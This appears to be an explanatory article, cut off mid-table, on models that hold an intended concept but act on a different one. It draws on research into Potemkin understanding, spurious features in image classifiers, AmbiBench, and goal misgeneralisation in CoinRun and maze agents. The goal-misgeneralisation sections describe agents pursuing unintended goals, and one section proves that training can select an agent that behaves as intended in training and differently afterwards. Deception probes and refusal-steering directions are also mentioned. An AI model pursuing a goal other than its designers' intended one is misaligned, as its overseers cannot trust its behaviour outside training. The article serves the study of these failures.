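# When an AI model holds the right concept but applies the wrong one

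## What it means to hold a concept and to apply one

A concept-selection failure occurs when an AI model holds the concept its user or trainer intended but applies a different one. Each concept may be a rule, a goal or the meaning of a word, and both fit the training examples or the wording of a request. Much of the research concerns large language models, which developers train to predict the next word in text and then to follow requests. Whether a model lacks a concept or fails to apply it matters in practice, because teaching a model more about a concept it already has may do little good.

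In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to explain an ABAB rhyming scheme. It correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly said they do not.

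### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common this is, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers themselves graded the definitions. The models then applied the same concepts by judging whether given examples were true instances, writing new instances under constraints (for example, about friendship, with dialogue and the word "gravity"), and editing examples to turn them into instances or non-instances.

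The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they gave a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misjudged about 28% of the examples they were asked to judge. The published failure rate for that task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would represent random guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong. Results varied widely by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the writing tasks on psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every one on game theory, where an example means a table of payoffs with exact properties.

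Experience with people leads us to expect that anyone who can define a concept correctly can also use it correctly, and Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this expectation. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to every string it treats as valid, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to every other string. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People misinterpret a concept in few and regular ways. For example, someone who believes that a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore catch every human misreading. This is why exams work on people, but they work on a language model only if its possible misreadings are the same as ours. If a model answers the whole keystone correctly but departs from *f*\* elsewhere, the researchers call this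 potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages.

In *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong rejected the study's premise, arguing that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. The critic added that the study has no human baseline, so nobody knows how often people who can define Pareto optimality would fail to construct an example of it. Mancoridis and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. When they enlarged the keystone to include correct judgements as well as a definition, performance on further questions rose only modestly. But the point about memorising still holds, because definitions of ABAB rhyme, for example, are common in print, and a model could reproduce one without any link to whatever produces its verse.

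Another test in the same study checks whether models judge their own examples consistently. Nine models wrote five instances and five non-instances of each concept, then judged them in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, did so 2% of the time or less. However, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when models had to answer new questions on a concept and then grade their own answers.

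### Three errors that look alike from outside

A model that gets an ABAB verse wrong may have no usable concept of the scheme. It may have the concept but make a mistake in carrying it out, such as misjudging how a word sounds. Or it may have the concept but follow a different pattern, such as rhyming each line with its neighbours. Only this third case is a concept-selection failure. GPT-4o's answer would fit it, because "soft" shares its vowel with "frost" and "lost", which end the lines on either side, but a single word isn't enough evidence to be sure.

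Showing that a model holds the right concept but applied the wrong one requires evidence that it holds the intended concept and that a different concept produced the behaviour. The best sign of a competing concept is that the wrong answers would all be right under some other rule, whereas slips follow no consistent pattern.

Some research on models that explain better than they perform is about errors in execution. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models can explain principles they cannot reliably carry out, because they learn separate pathways for explaining and executing. A model that describes long multiplication perfectly and then drops a carry has made a mistake while multiplying, but it has not applied a different concept of multiplication.

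Grid puzzles make it easier to separate holding a concept from applying it. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) had three models give both the finished grid and the rule in words, and human graders marked the rules separately. When a model states the right rule but produces the wrong grid, this suggests that it executed the rule badly. A rule that fits the demonstrations but misses the intended abstraction suggests that the model used a competing concept, though it may have had the intended one as well.

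*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) asked models to write the rule as a working computer program, which is harder to recite than a definition. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In fresh sessions, the models then judged examples, invented new ones and worked backwards from output to input. When the program was right and the other answer was wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21.1% of the time. On 50 newly made puzzles, the share was 17.1%, from a smaller sample. So recent models also contradict rules they have stated correctly.

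It is less clear whether they slipped or followed another rule, but one result suggests the latter. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 47% of the false examples that came from human errors, and none of those that came from a deliberately damaged version of the correct program. Beger and colleagues observe that people's errors often come from applying a related but incorrect reading of the rule, though they allow that some are small mistakes that are hard to spot.

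### Why training leaves the choice open

Examples can easily fit two concepts, as one ARC puzzle shows. Each demonstration is a grid of three rows and three columns with one grey cell per row, and the position of the grey cell sets the colour of the row. A program that other researchers wrote to generate more examples keeps this format. A second program allows wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row by the region that holds the differently coloured cell. Both rules fit every demonstration. Examples are underspecified when, like these, they fit more than one concept and give no ground for choosing between them.

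Bayes' rule offers a compact description of what decides the matter:

P(concept | examples) ∝ P(concept) × P(examples | concept)

The term on the left is the probability of a concept given the examples. P(concept), the prior, is its probability before seeing them. P(examples | concept), the likelihood, measures how well the concept predicts the examples. If two concepts predict every example equally well, their likelihoods cancel, so only their priors determine which is more probable.

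*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which developers train a model to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. The intended concept is "this code is correct", and a competing concept is "the engineer would call this code correct". To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that the engineer judges all the training code correctly and that each concept predicts each label with probability 0.99, which leaves 1% for clerical errors. Suppose also that the prior is 0.2 for the intended concept and 0.6 for the competing one, with the remaining 0.2 spread over rules that the examples exclude.

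After 100 examples, both likelihoods are 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.366. The products are 0.073 and 0.220, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.25 for the intended concept and 0.75 for the competing one. After 10,000 examples, the likelihoods are tiny but still equal, so the results are still 0.25 and 0.75.

We now add one program with a bug that would fool the engineer, which the developers label as faulty because a test exposed it. This label has probability 0.99 under the intended concept and 0.01 under the competing one. The products are 0.2475 and 0.0075, which puts the intended concept at 97%. Because the concepts disagree on this example, it changes their probabilities more than ten thousand examples on which they agree would. If the engineer had been fooled and passed the program, the same calculation would have put the competing concept above 99%.

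The numbers are invented, and no network stores a table of priors. The prior stands for everything besides the examples at hand that makes one rule easier to learn, including the network's design and its earlier training. Two known influences are a pattern's simplicity and its frequency. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, reports that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones, and that language models acquire words largely in order of frequency. The same reasoning applies to a single request, with the wording in place of the examples. If the wording fits two readings, the one that training made more likely has the advantage.

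In this use, the formula describes which concept governs behaviour. A concept that doesn't govern behaviour may still be present in the model. For example, a model that can predict which bugs an engineer will miss may well represent those bugs.

Goal misgeneralisation is the failure that results when training does not settle which goal an agent learns. By Friedl and colleagues' definition, the agent acts optimally by the training objective across the training distribution (the situations that training covers), but in new situations it acts optimally by some other objective and does very badly by the original one. This excludes agents that simply lose their skill in new situations. An agent meets the definition if it learns to collect a coin at the end of a game level and later runs expertly past a coin placed elsewhere.

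Friedl and colleagues also prove that this can happen whenever two sufficiently different objectives make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation. An agent that follows the training objective during training and the other one afterwards earns a perfect score throughout training, so a training method that may return any agent with a perfect score may return this one. The result establishes a risk but not its probability, and it assumes that the method isn't biased towards some perfect scorers over others. Real methods do have such biases, known as priors, and the theorem would not apply to a method whose priors favoured the intended goal. However, it is difficult to know in advance that a method has such priors.

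The definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require the agent to represent the intended goal. A simple game-playing network might have no separate concept of the coin and still meet both conditions. A case of goal misgeneralisation therefore counts as a concept-selection failure only if there is further evidence that the agent held the intended concept while pursuing a different goal.

### Four kinds of evidence that a model holds a concept

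Definitions are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to memorise. Asking a model to check a definition can also give misleading results. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models with slightly altered versions of correct definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models in the test accepted a false version that at least one simpler model rejected. One correct definition described spare components that stay idle until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the false version omitted the quoted words. The reasoning models probably filled in the missing phrase from what they already knew. In some cases, a model noted in its written reasoning that a definition might be flawed but accepted it anyway.

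**Judgement on request** means asking a model whether a particular item falls under the concept. New items make it harder for the model to answer from memory, and judgement can reveal a concept that is not apparent in what the model produces itself. In one set of tasks in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 when they judged acceptable items one by one. When they had to list the acceptable items themselves, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. However, judgement cannot show that a model uses the concept when no one asks about it, because the question names the concept and the original task may not.

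**Linear probes** test whether a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes a text, contain a particular piece of information. To probe for the tense of a sentence, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record "past" or "present". The researcher then fits a simple classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. To check the classifier itself, researchers also train it on random labels, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how far the accuracy with real labels exceeds this baseline.

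Even a sound probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Probe accuracy fell sharply when the models' word representations started from random values instead of values learned earlier from other text, so much of the tense information came from that earlier learning. These models were small by present standards, but large language models also carry a great deal of information that any given task does not need.

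**Interventions on activations** directly test whether a model uses the information it holds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a probe to BERT, an early language model from Google, and deleted from the activations the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. Probes had identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information did not make word prediction worse. With the words visible, accuracy was 94.0% before the deletion and 94.2% after. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as its own training does, accuracy fell by less than one point. Deleting information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with the words visible lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%,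 while deleting an equal number of random directions left it near 90%. Both properties had been easy to read from the activations, but only part of speech mattered much to the output at that stage.

The method depends on the probe finding the right directions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature would give perfect accuracy. Their example is a model that predicts profession, probed for gender. Common training methods favour the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. Suppose the people nearest the boundary have gender values of +1 and −1 and matching profession values of +1 and −1, while the clearer cases have gender values of +3 and −3 and profession values of −1 and +1. A boundary based on gender alone separates everyone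 and leaves a gap of 1 on each side. A boundary that weighs both features equally leaves a gap of about 1.41, which is (1 + 1)/√2 for the close cases and (3 − 1)/√2 for the clear ones, so training favours it over the boundary based on gender alone.

Deleting the mixed direction damages the information about profession, so the model's predictions get worse and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had been using gender. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that deletion destroyed more of the information needed for the main task when the correlation was stronger, until the classifier was guessing at random. BERT's drop in accuracy after part-of-speech information was deleted may have the same cause, although Elazar and colleagues checked for this by supplying the deleted labels separately and retraining the final layers, and accuracy recovered.

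A probe is a classifier trained on examples, so its training can be underspecified too. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) probed language models for writers' proficiency in a foreign language. Average agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on familiar collections of texts to 0.379 on new ones, apparently because the probes relied on language and topic. The activations may still contain the right signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that deception probes could transfer to new data when restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components of the activations. Finding those components required labelled examples from the new data, which a researcher in an unfamiliar situation does not have.

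Interventions can also add information. For example, researchers average a model's activations over requests that it refuses and subtract the average over requests that it accepts. They then add the difference, called a direction, to the model's activations while it processes a new request. In work that Barez and colleagues review, such changes strongly altered how often models refused. A consistent change in behaviour is good evidence that the direction has a causal effect, though adding it may change several features at once. When researchers instead delete information, behaviour may stay the same because the network keeps a second copy elsewhere, so a null result does not prove that the concept was unused.

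## Early experiments in which the training examples fit two rules

Researchers can find out which of two rules a network has learned by training it on examples where the rules almost always agree and then testing it where they disagree. In 2021 and 2022, separate groups ran such experiments on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. The models are old, but the researchers knew exactly which rules their examples fitted, and outsiders rarely know that about a commercial chatbot's training.

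### Birds and their backgrounds

Waterbirds, a standard test for image classifiers, places birds from photographs on backgrounds from separate photographs of land or water. The classifier must decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so a classifier could do well on them using only the background. The background is therefore a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. The two matching combinations of bird and background have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, while the two mismatched combinations have 184 and 56.

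Average accuracy hides failures on the rare combinations, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 98.1%, with each combination weighted by its share of the training images, and its worst-group accuracy was 74.9%.

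A network like this has two parts. The feature extractor, a long stack of layers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score for each class, and the network picks the class with the higher score. Kirichenko and colleagues left the feature extractor unchanged and replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. They did this ten times with different random selections and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell to 94.2%, as expected, because the background does help on images like those in the training set.

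The new layer could only reweight features that already existed, so those features must have carried information about the bird. However, the new layer is in effect a linear probe, which can detect information that the original network never used. A second test avoids this problem because it involves no retraining. The researchers trained networks on four versions of the data and showed each network birds on natural backgrounds and on plain grey.

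| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training images included no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. It misclassified more than half the images in its worst group, but it classified birds on a grey background almost as accurately as the network trained on balanced data. Its original last layer therefore used the bird when there was no scenery to outweigh it.

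The bottom row is a reason for caution in treating the roughly 74% from ordinary training as evidence of a competing rule. A network that had seen birds only on grey could not have learned a rule about backgrounds, but it did about equally badly on natural images, perhaps because all scenery was new to it. A low score on mismatched images can therefore come from distraction as well as from a competing rule, though the 38.4% is better evidence of a competing rule than the 74% is.

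Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In an invented example, suppose a duck adds 2 points in favour of "waterbird" and a forest behind it subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". Against a grey background, the total is 2 and the network answers "waterbird". If a new last layer cuts the background's weight to a tenth, the total in the forest becomes 1.7 and the network correctly answers "waterbird".

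The same repair worked on other data. On a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men make up 1% of the images, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller for BERT, an early language model, on two text tasks. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% on judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" are the spurious cue, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on detecting toxic comments. On both tasks, methods that trained the whole network with more information about the groups did not do much better.

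### Where the bird came from, and when it gets lost

The network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it was trained on Waterbirds. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) measured how much this earlier training contributed in *Freeze then Train*. They fitted a last layer to the ImageNet features without training the feature extractor further, and worst-group accuracy was 93.2%, compared with 95.0% after full training on Waterbirds. The network therefore had most of the features it used to tell the birds apart before it was trained on the misleading backgrounds, and that training did not remove them.

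Earlier training can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks that started from random values. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture below, which was the intended concept. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. With a new last layer, they could still classify the lower picture well if it was another digit or an item of clothing. If it was a photograph of a car or a truck, a new last layer helped when the digit had matched the label 99% of the time in training, but not when it had always matched. So a spurious cue that always matches the label and is much simpler than the intended concept can keep a network from learning that concept properly, in which case the error is due to a missing concept rather than a concept-selection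 failure.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, followed this process during training, using artificial data that let them set the difficulty of each rule. The inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. In one experiment, the intended rule was to multiply ten particular entries together, and the spurious rule was to multiply four others. Flipping any one of the ten entries flips the answer, so a network must use all of them, which makes the longer product harder to learn. The network took longer to learn the intended rule when the spurious rule was simpler or agreed with the label more often. The delay grew suddenly once the agreement passed a certain level. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the intended rule, even when the two rules agreed 99% of the time. Slower learning led to worse final performance when data was limited.

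Qiu and colleagues also found a reason retraining the last layer works. Some neurons specialised in the spurious rule and others in the intended one, and the network kept both groups even after it had fully learned the intended rule. Retraining helped mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group.

A different problem arises when labels are unreliable. In Waterbirds the label always matches the bird, whereas the background disagrees with the label 5% of the time. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when some labels are wrong, so that even a perfect reading of the bird would sometimes disagree with them. In a simplified linear model, they show that training gives the intended feature this share of the weight:

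α = s² / (c² + s²)

Here *c* measures the noise in the label's link to the intended feature, and *s* measures the noise in its link to the spurious one. If *c* is zero, α is 1 and the bird gets all the weight. If *c* is twice *s*, α is 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. A new last layer must then multiply the learned mixture by about five to predict well without the background, but this also multiplies the part that comes from the background. Ye and colleagues prove that when *c* is smaller than *s*, the error after retraining approaches at most 1 + c²/s² times the lowest possible error, or 1.25 times if *c* is half of *s*.

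This model assumes unlimited data and very long training. Real classifiers depend on the background even when *c* is zero, perhaps partly because of the slow learning that Qiu and colleagues observed. But the prediction about wrong labels was correct on Waterbirds. With 10% of labels flipped, a new last layer reached 87.6% accuracy using features from the network trained on Waterbirds and 93.1% using the original ImageNet features, so the training had damaged information that the original features contained. This damage appeared once 6% of the labels were wrong, the point at which the background predicted the label more reliably than the bird did. Freezing a quarter of the original features before training kept accuracy at 92.4% with 10% of labels flipped.

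Even when a new last layer fails, the concept may still be present earlier in the network. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that earlier layers are often much more useful than the last ones for classifying unfamiliar data. One likely reason is that the final layers represent all images of a class almost identically and discard details that mattered less in training.

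Retraining only the last layer also had less effect on a network's preference for texture over shape. Given an image with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Both changes lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the whole network trained this way.

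### A duck in a canyon

Language models can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, and these examples can also fit two rules. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test of how models and people choose between such rules. Suppose a prompt labels "The duck is in the canyon" X and "The director is in the museum" Y. X may stand for sentences that mention an animal or for sentences that mention an outdoor location. The label for "The hiker is in the meadow" would show which rule is intended, because that sentence mentions an outdoor location but no animal, so it is labelled X only if the rule is about location.

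AmbiBench has six such rules in three pairs. One pair concerns animals and locations. In another, sentences vary in whether they mention a religious leader and whether the pronoun is "he" or "she". In the third, they vary in whether they contain a proper noun and whether they contain a negation. In the first experiment, models saw two labelled examples that fitted both rules of a pair and then had to label a sentence that separated them. An instruction either named the category or replaced it with the words "category withheld". Each model received 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. The researchers also recruited 84 people, who answered one prompt each, so there are about seven human answers for each combination of rule and kind of instruction.

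When the category was withheld, nothing in the prompt favoured either rule, and people and many of the models scored about 50%. But people chose negation every time. They evidently find "is not" more noticeable than a proper name, a strong Bayesian prior that the models did not share.

When the instruction named the category, people were right every time on all but one of the rules. Two of OpenAI's large models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. Both had further training on human feedback, which included examples of people's requests and highly rated answers. Smaller models with this training did poorly, and so did large models without it, including OpenAI's davinci, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo, with 178 billion.

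If a model labels sentences correctly when told to look for animals but follows another rule when given only examples, its errors come from its choice of rule. A model that fails even when told the category may be unable to follow the instruction, so its errors when given only examples are weak evidence of how it chooses a rule.

The second experiment withheld the category but provided up to 20 labelled examples. It used 720 prompts per model and 96 human participants. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with a Bayesian oracle, an ideal learner that guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and is always right afterwards. The first example can't distinguish the two features, and each later one has an even chance of doing so. After five examples, the chance that both features still fit is (1/2)⁴, or one in 16. The oracle guesses in those cases and gets half of them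 right, so its overall accuracy is about 97%. After 20 examples, the chance that both still fit is about one in 500,000.

Every model scored well below the oracle, but text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, who may have grown tired over 20 questions. By the end of the 20 examples, even the smallest models always answered X or Y, so misunderstanding the format does not explain their low scores. Neither size nor feedback training alone was enough to raise scores. Without feedback training, the small model curie reliably beat the much larger davinci. Feedback training made davinci much better but curie worse. This finding comes from a handful of commercial models that may have differed in other ways, such as their training data.

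The researchers got firmer evidence about what helped by fine-tuning davinci, which had no feedback training, on 272 short sequences of ambiguous examples drawn from four of the rules. When they tested it on the remaining two, it matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar sequences in which only one feature varied did not improve its performance. So davinci had learned something about choosing between rules that also applied to rules its fine-tuning had not covered. Feedback data may have taught the larger models the same thing, since some of it combined instructions with examples, but OpenAI has not published the data.

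Models that chose the right rule often could not name it, so failing to name a concept is weak evidence that a model lacks it. After the 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues asked the two best models what the withheld category was. The models sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but mostly failed on the other rules. The reverse happened in the ABAB rhyme case, where GPT-4o could state the rule but did not apply it.

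Tamkin and colleagues also tried a more practical task, in which text-davinci-002 wrote commands to create online storage for named people. Both examples in the prompt had Japanese names and placed the storage in Japan. They fit either a rule that all storage belongs in Japan or a rule that the location should suit the person's name. The model chose a location outside Japan far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included a third example that placed storage in Japan for a name of the same national origin as the one in the request, the model almost always chose Japan. A user might not notice a wrong location, because it is one setting in a long command.

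All of these results come from 2022 models, so they cannot show whether current models still fall short of the oracle. *Ambig-DS* (2026) applies a similar idea to data-science agents, with 112 tasks that each come in an ambiguous and a fully specified version. The ambiguous version leaves unclear either what the agent should predict or how its predictions will be scored. Like the instruction that names the category in AmbiBench, the fully specified version shows whether the agent can do the task once it knows which task is meant.

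### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the game agent that runs past a coin. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

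The agent picks up many coins by accident because the coin often lies on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent with standard training collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it reached the end and jumped up and down indefinitely with the coin to its left. An agent trained with another method collected the coin in 65.42% of levels and went back for it in the same situation.

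Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and across 950 images it did not discernibly change when a coin was present. The two parts had therefore learned different rules, and neither was the intended one.

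These tests give strong evidence for a competing concept but do not show that the agent held the intended one. There are some hints that it did. *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of a network trained on CoinRun, describes internal features that detect objects in the game. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate, the coin had a strong effect, though the wall's was at least as strong. But a feature that responds to a coin beside the end wall may not respond to one in the middle of a level. Intervening on such a feature would be a stronger test.

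The agent missed the coin far less often when 2% of its training levels had a coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication with coins spread over the last 20% of each level produced an agent that found coins anywhere. These results fit the Bayesian account, in which a few examples that separate two rules outweigh many that don't. They don't show that the original agent already had the concept of a coin, because Langosco and colleagues trained a separate agent for each mixture of levels. The bird experiment, by contrast, kept the features fixed and changed only the last layer.

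In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to get there. Whether this is an error depends on what the designer wanted, since "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training equally well. But the result shows that the agent's prior favoured colour over shape.

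### Cheese in a maze

There is direct evidence of the intended concept in a related agent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes, and in one version the cheese always lay within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested this agent with the cheese placed anywhere, using about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and otherwise usually headed for the corner.

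A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. Straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that planned efficient routes would not need this information, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to draw the agent.

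About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels, in which each position corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations could make the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the place corresponding to that activation.

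The 11 channels are only part of the mechanism, however. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The channels also carry other information. Over whole mazes, swapping them changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by an average of 0.88% even when the cheese position stayed the same, and by only modestly more, 1.26%, when it was random. Swapping 11 channels picked at random changed the probabilities by 0.5% to 0.6%.

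Edits often failed when the target lay far from the route to the top-right corner, and the agent went towards the corner instead. The researchers had put the target's location into the channels, so a missing signal there cannot explain these failures. Later layers apparently gave the signal too little weight to overcome the agent's tendency to go to the corner, although the edit may also have been incomplete, since it left the other tracking mechanisms unchanged. The maze agent is a better candidate for a concept-selection failure than the coin agent, because it had a signal for the cheese that affected its moves and still went to the corner in some mazes.

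Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these agents, with the cheese placed in regions ranging from the single top-right corner square to the top-right 15 × 15 squares. Agents trained with larger regions found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often. Mini and colleagues found that even the agent trained on the largest region was less likely to go for the cheese the further the cheese was from the corner. The agents trained on the single square or the 2 × 2 region did not seek cheese outside the top-right corner. The 11 channels are in the agent trained on the 5 × 5 region, where the cheese moved around enough for its position to matter. Training was less likely to produce such channels in an agent whose cheese never moved. The coin agent is more like the agent trained on the single square, because its coin was always at the end of the level.

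## The car wash question and its unstated condition

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. According to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. He should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, a condition so obvious to people that the question leaves it out.

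Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a service that gives access to models from many companies. In a single run, 42 models answered "walk". When he repeated the question ten times per model, five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. The wrong answers gave much the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. These would be good reasons if the person had to get there but the car did not. The intended concept is a trip that gets the car washed, and the competing one is the best way for a person to cover a short distance.

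A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar gave the answer "drive", with the explanation that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. Its outputs in the ten further runs contained the same argument, but the answer was "walk" every time.

### How distance and the condition combine

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to find out how much it affects the answer. Their revised version of September 2026 covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Running a model directly gives access to the probability it assigns to each possible next word, so the researchers did not need it to write a reply. They added the word "Final:" where the reply would begin and computed a score:

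s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a negative score means the reverse. The logarithms are natural, so a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

The researchers tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. If the unstated condition decided the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance and its curve would be flat. If the condition were only one influence among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee shop curve but lie lower:

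s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

Here *d* is the distance and δ is a negative number that hardly depends on *d*. In all seven models, the car wash curve followed the coffee shop curve at a lower level, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average shift (δ) | First distance tested at which "drive" wins for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
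| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
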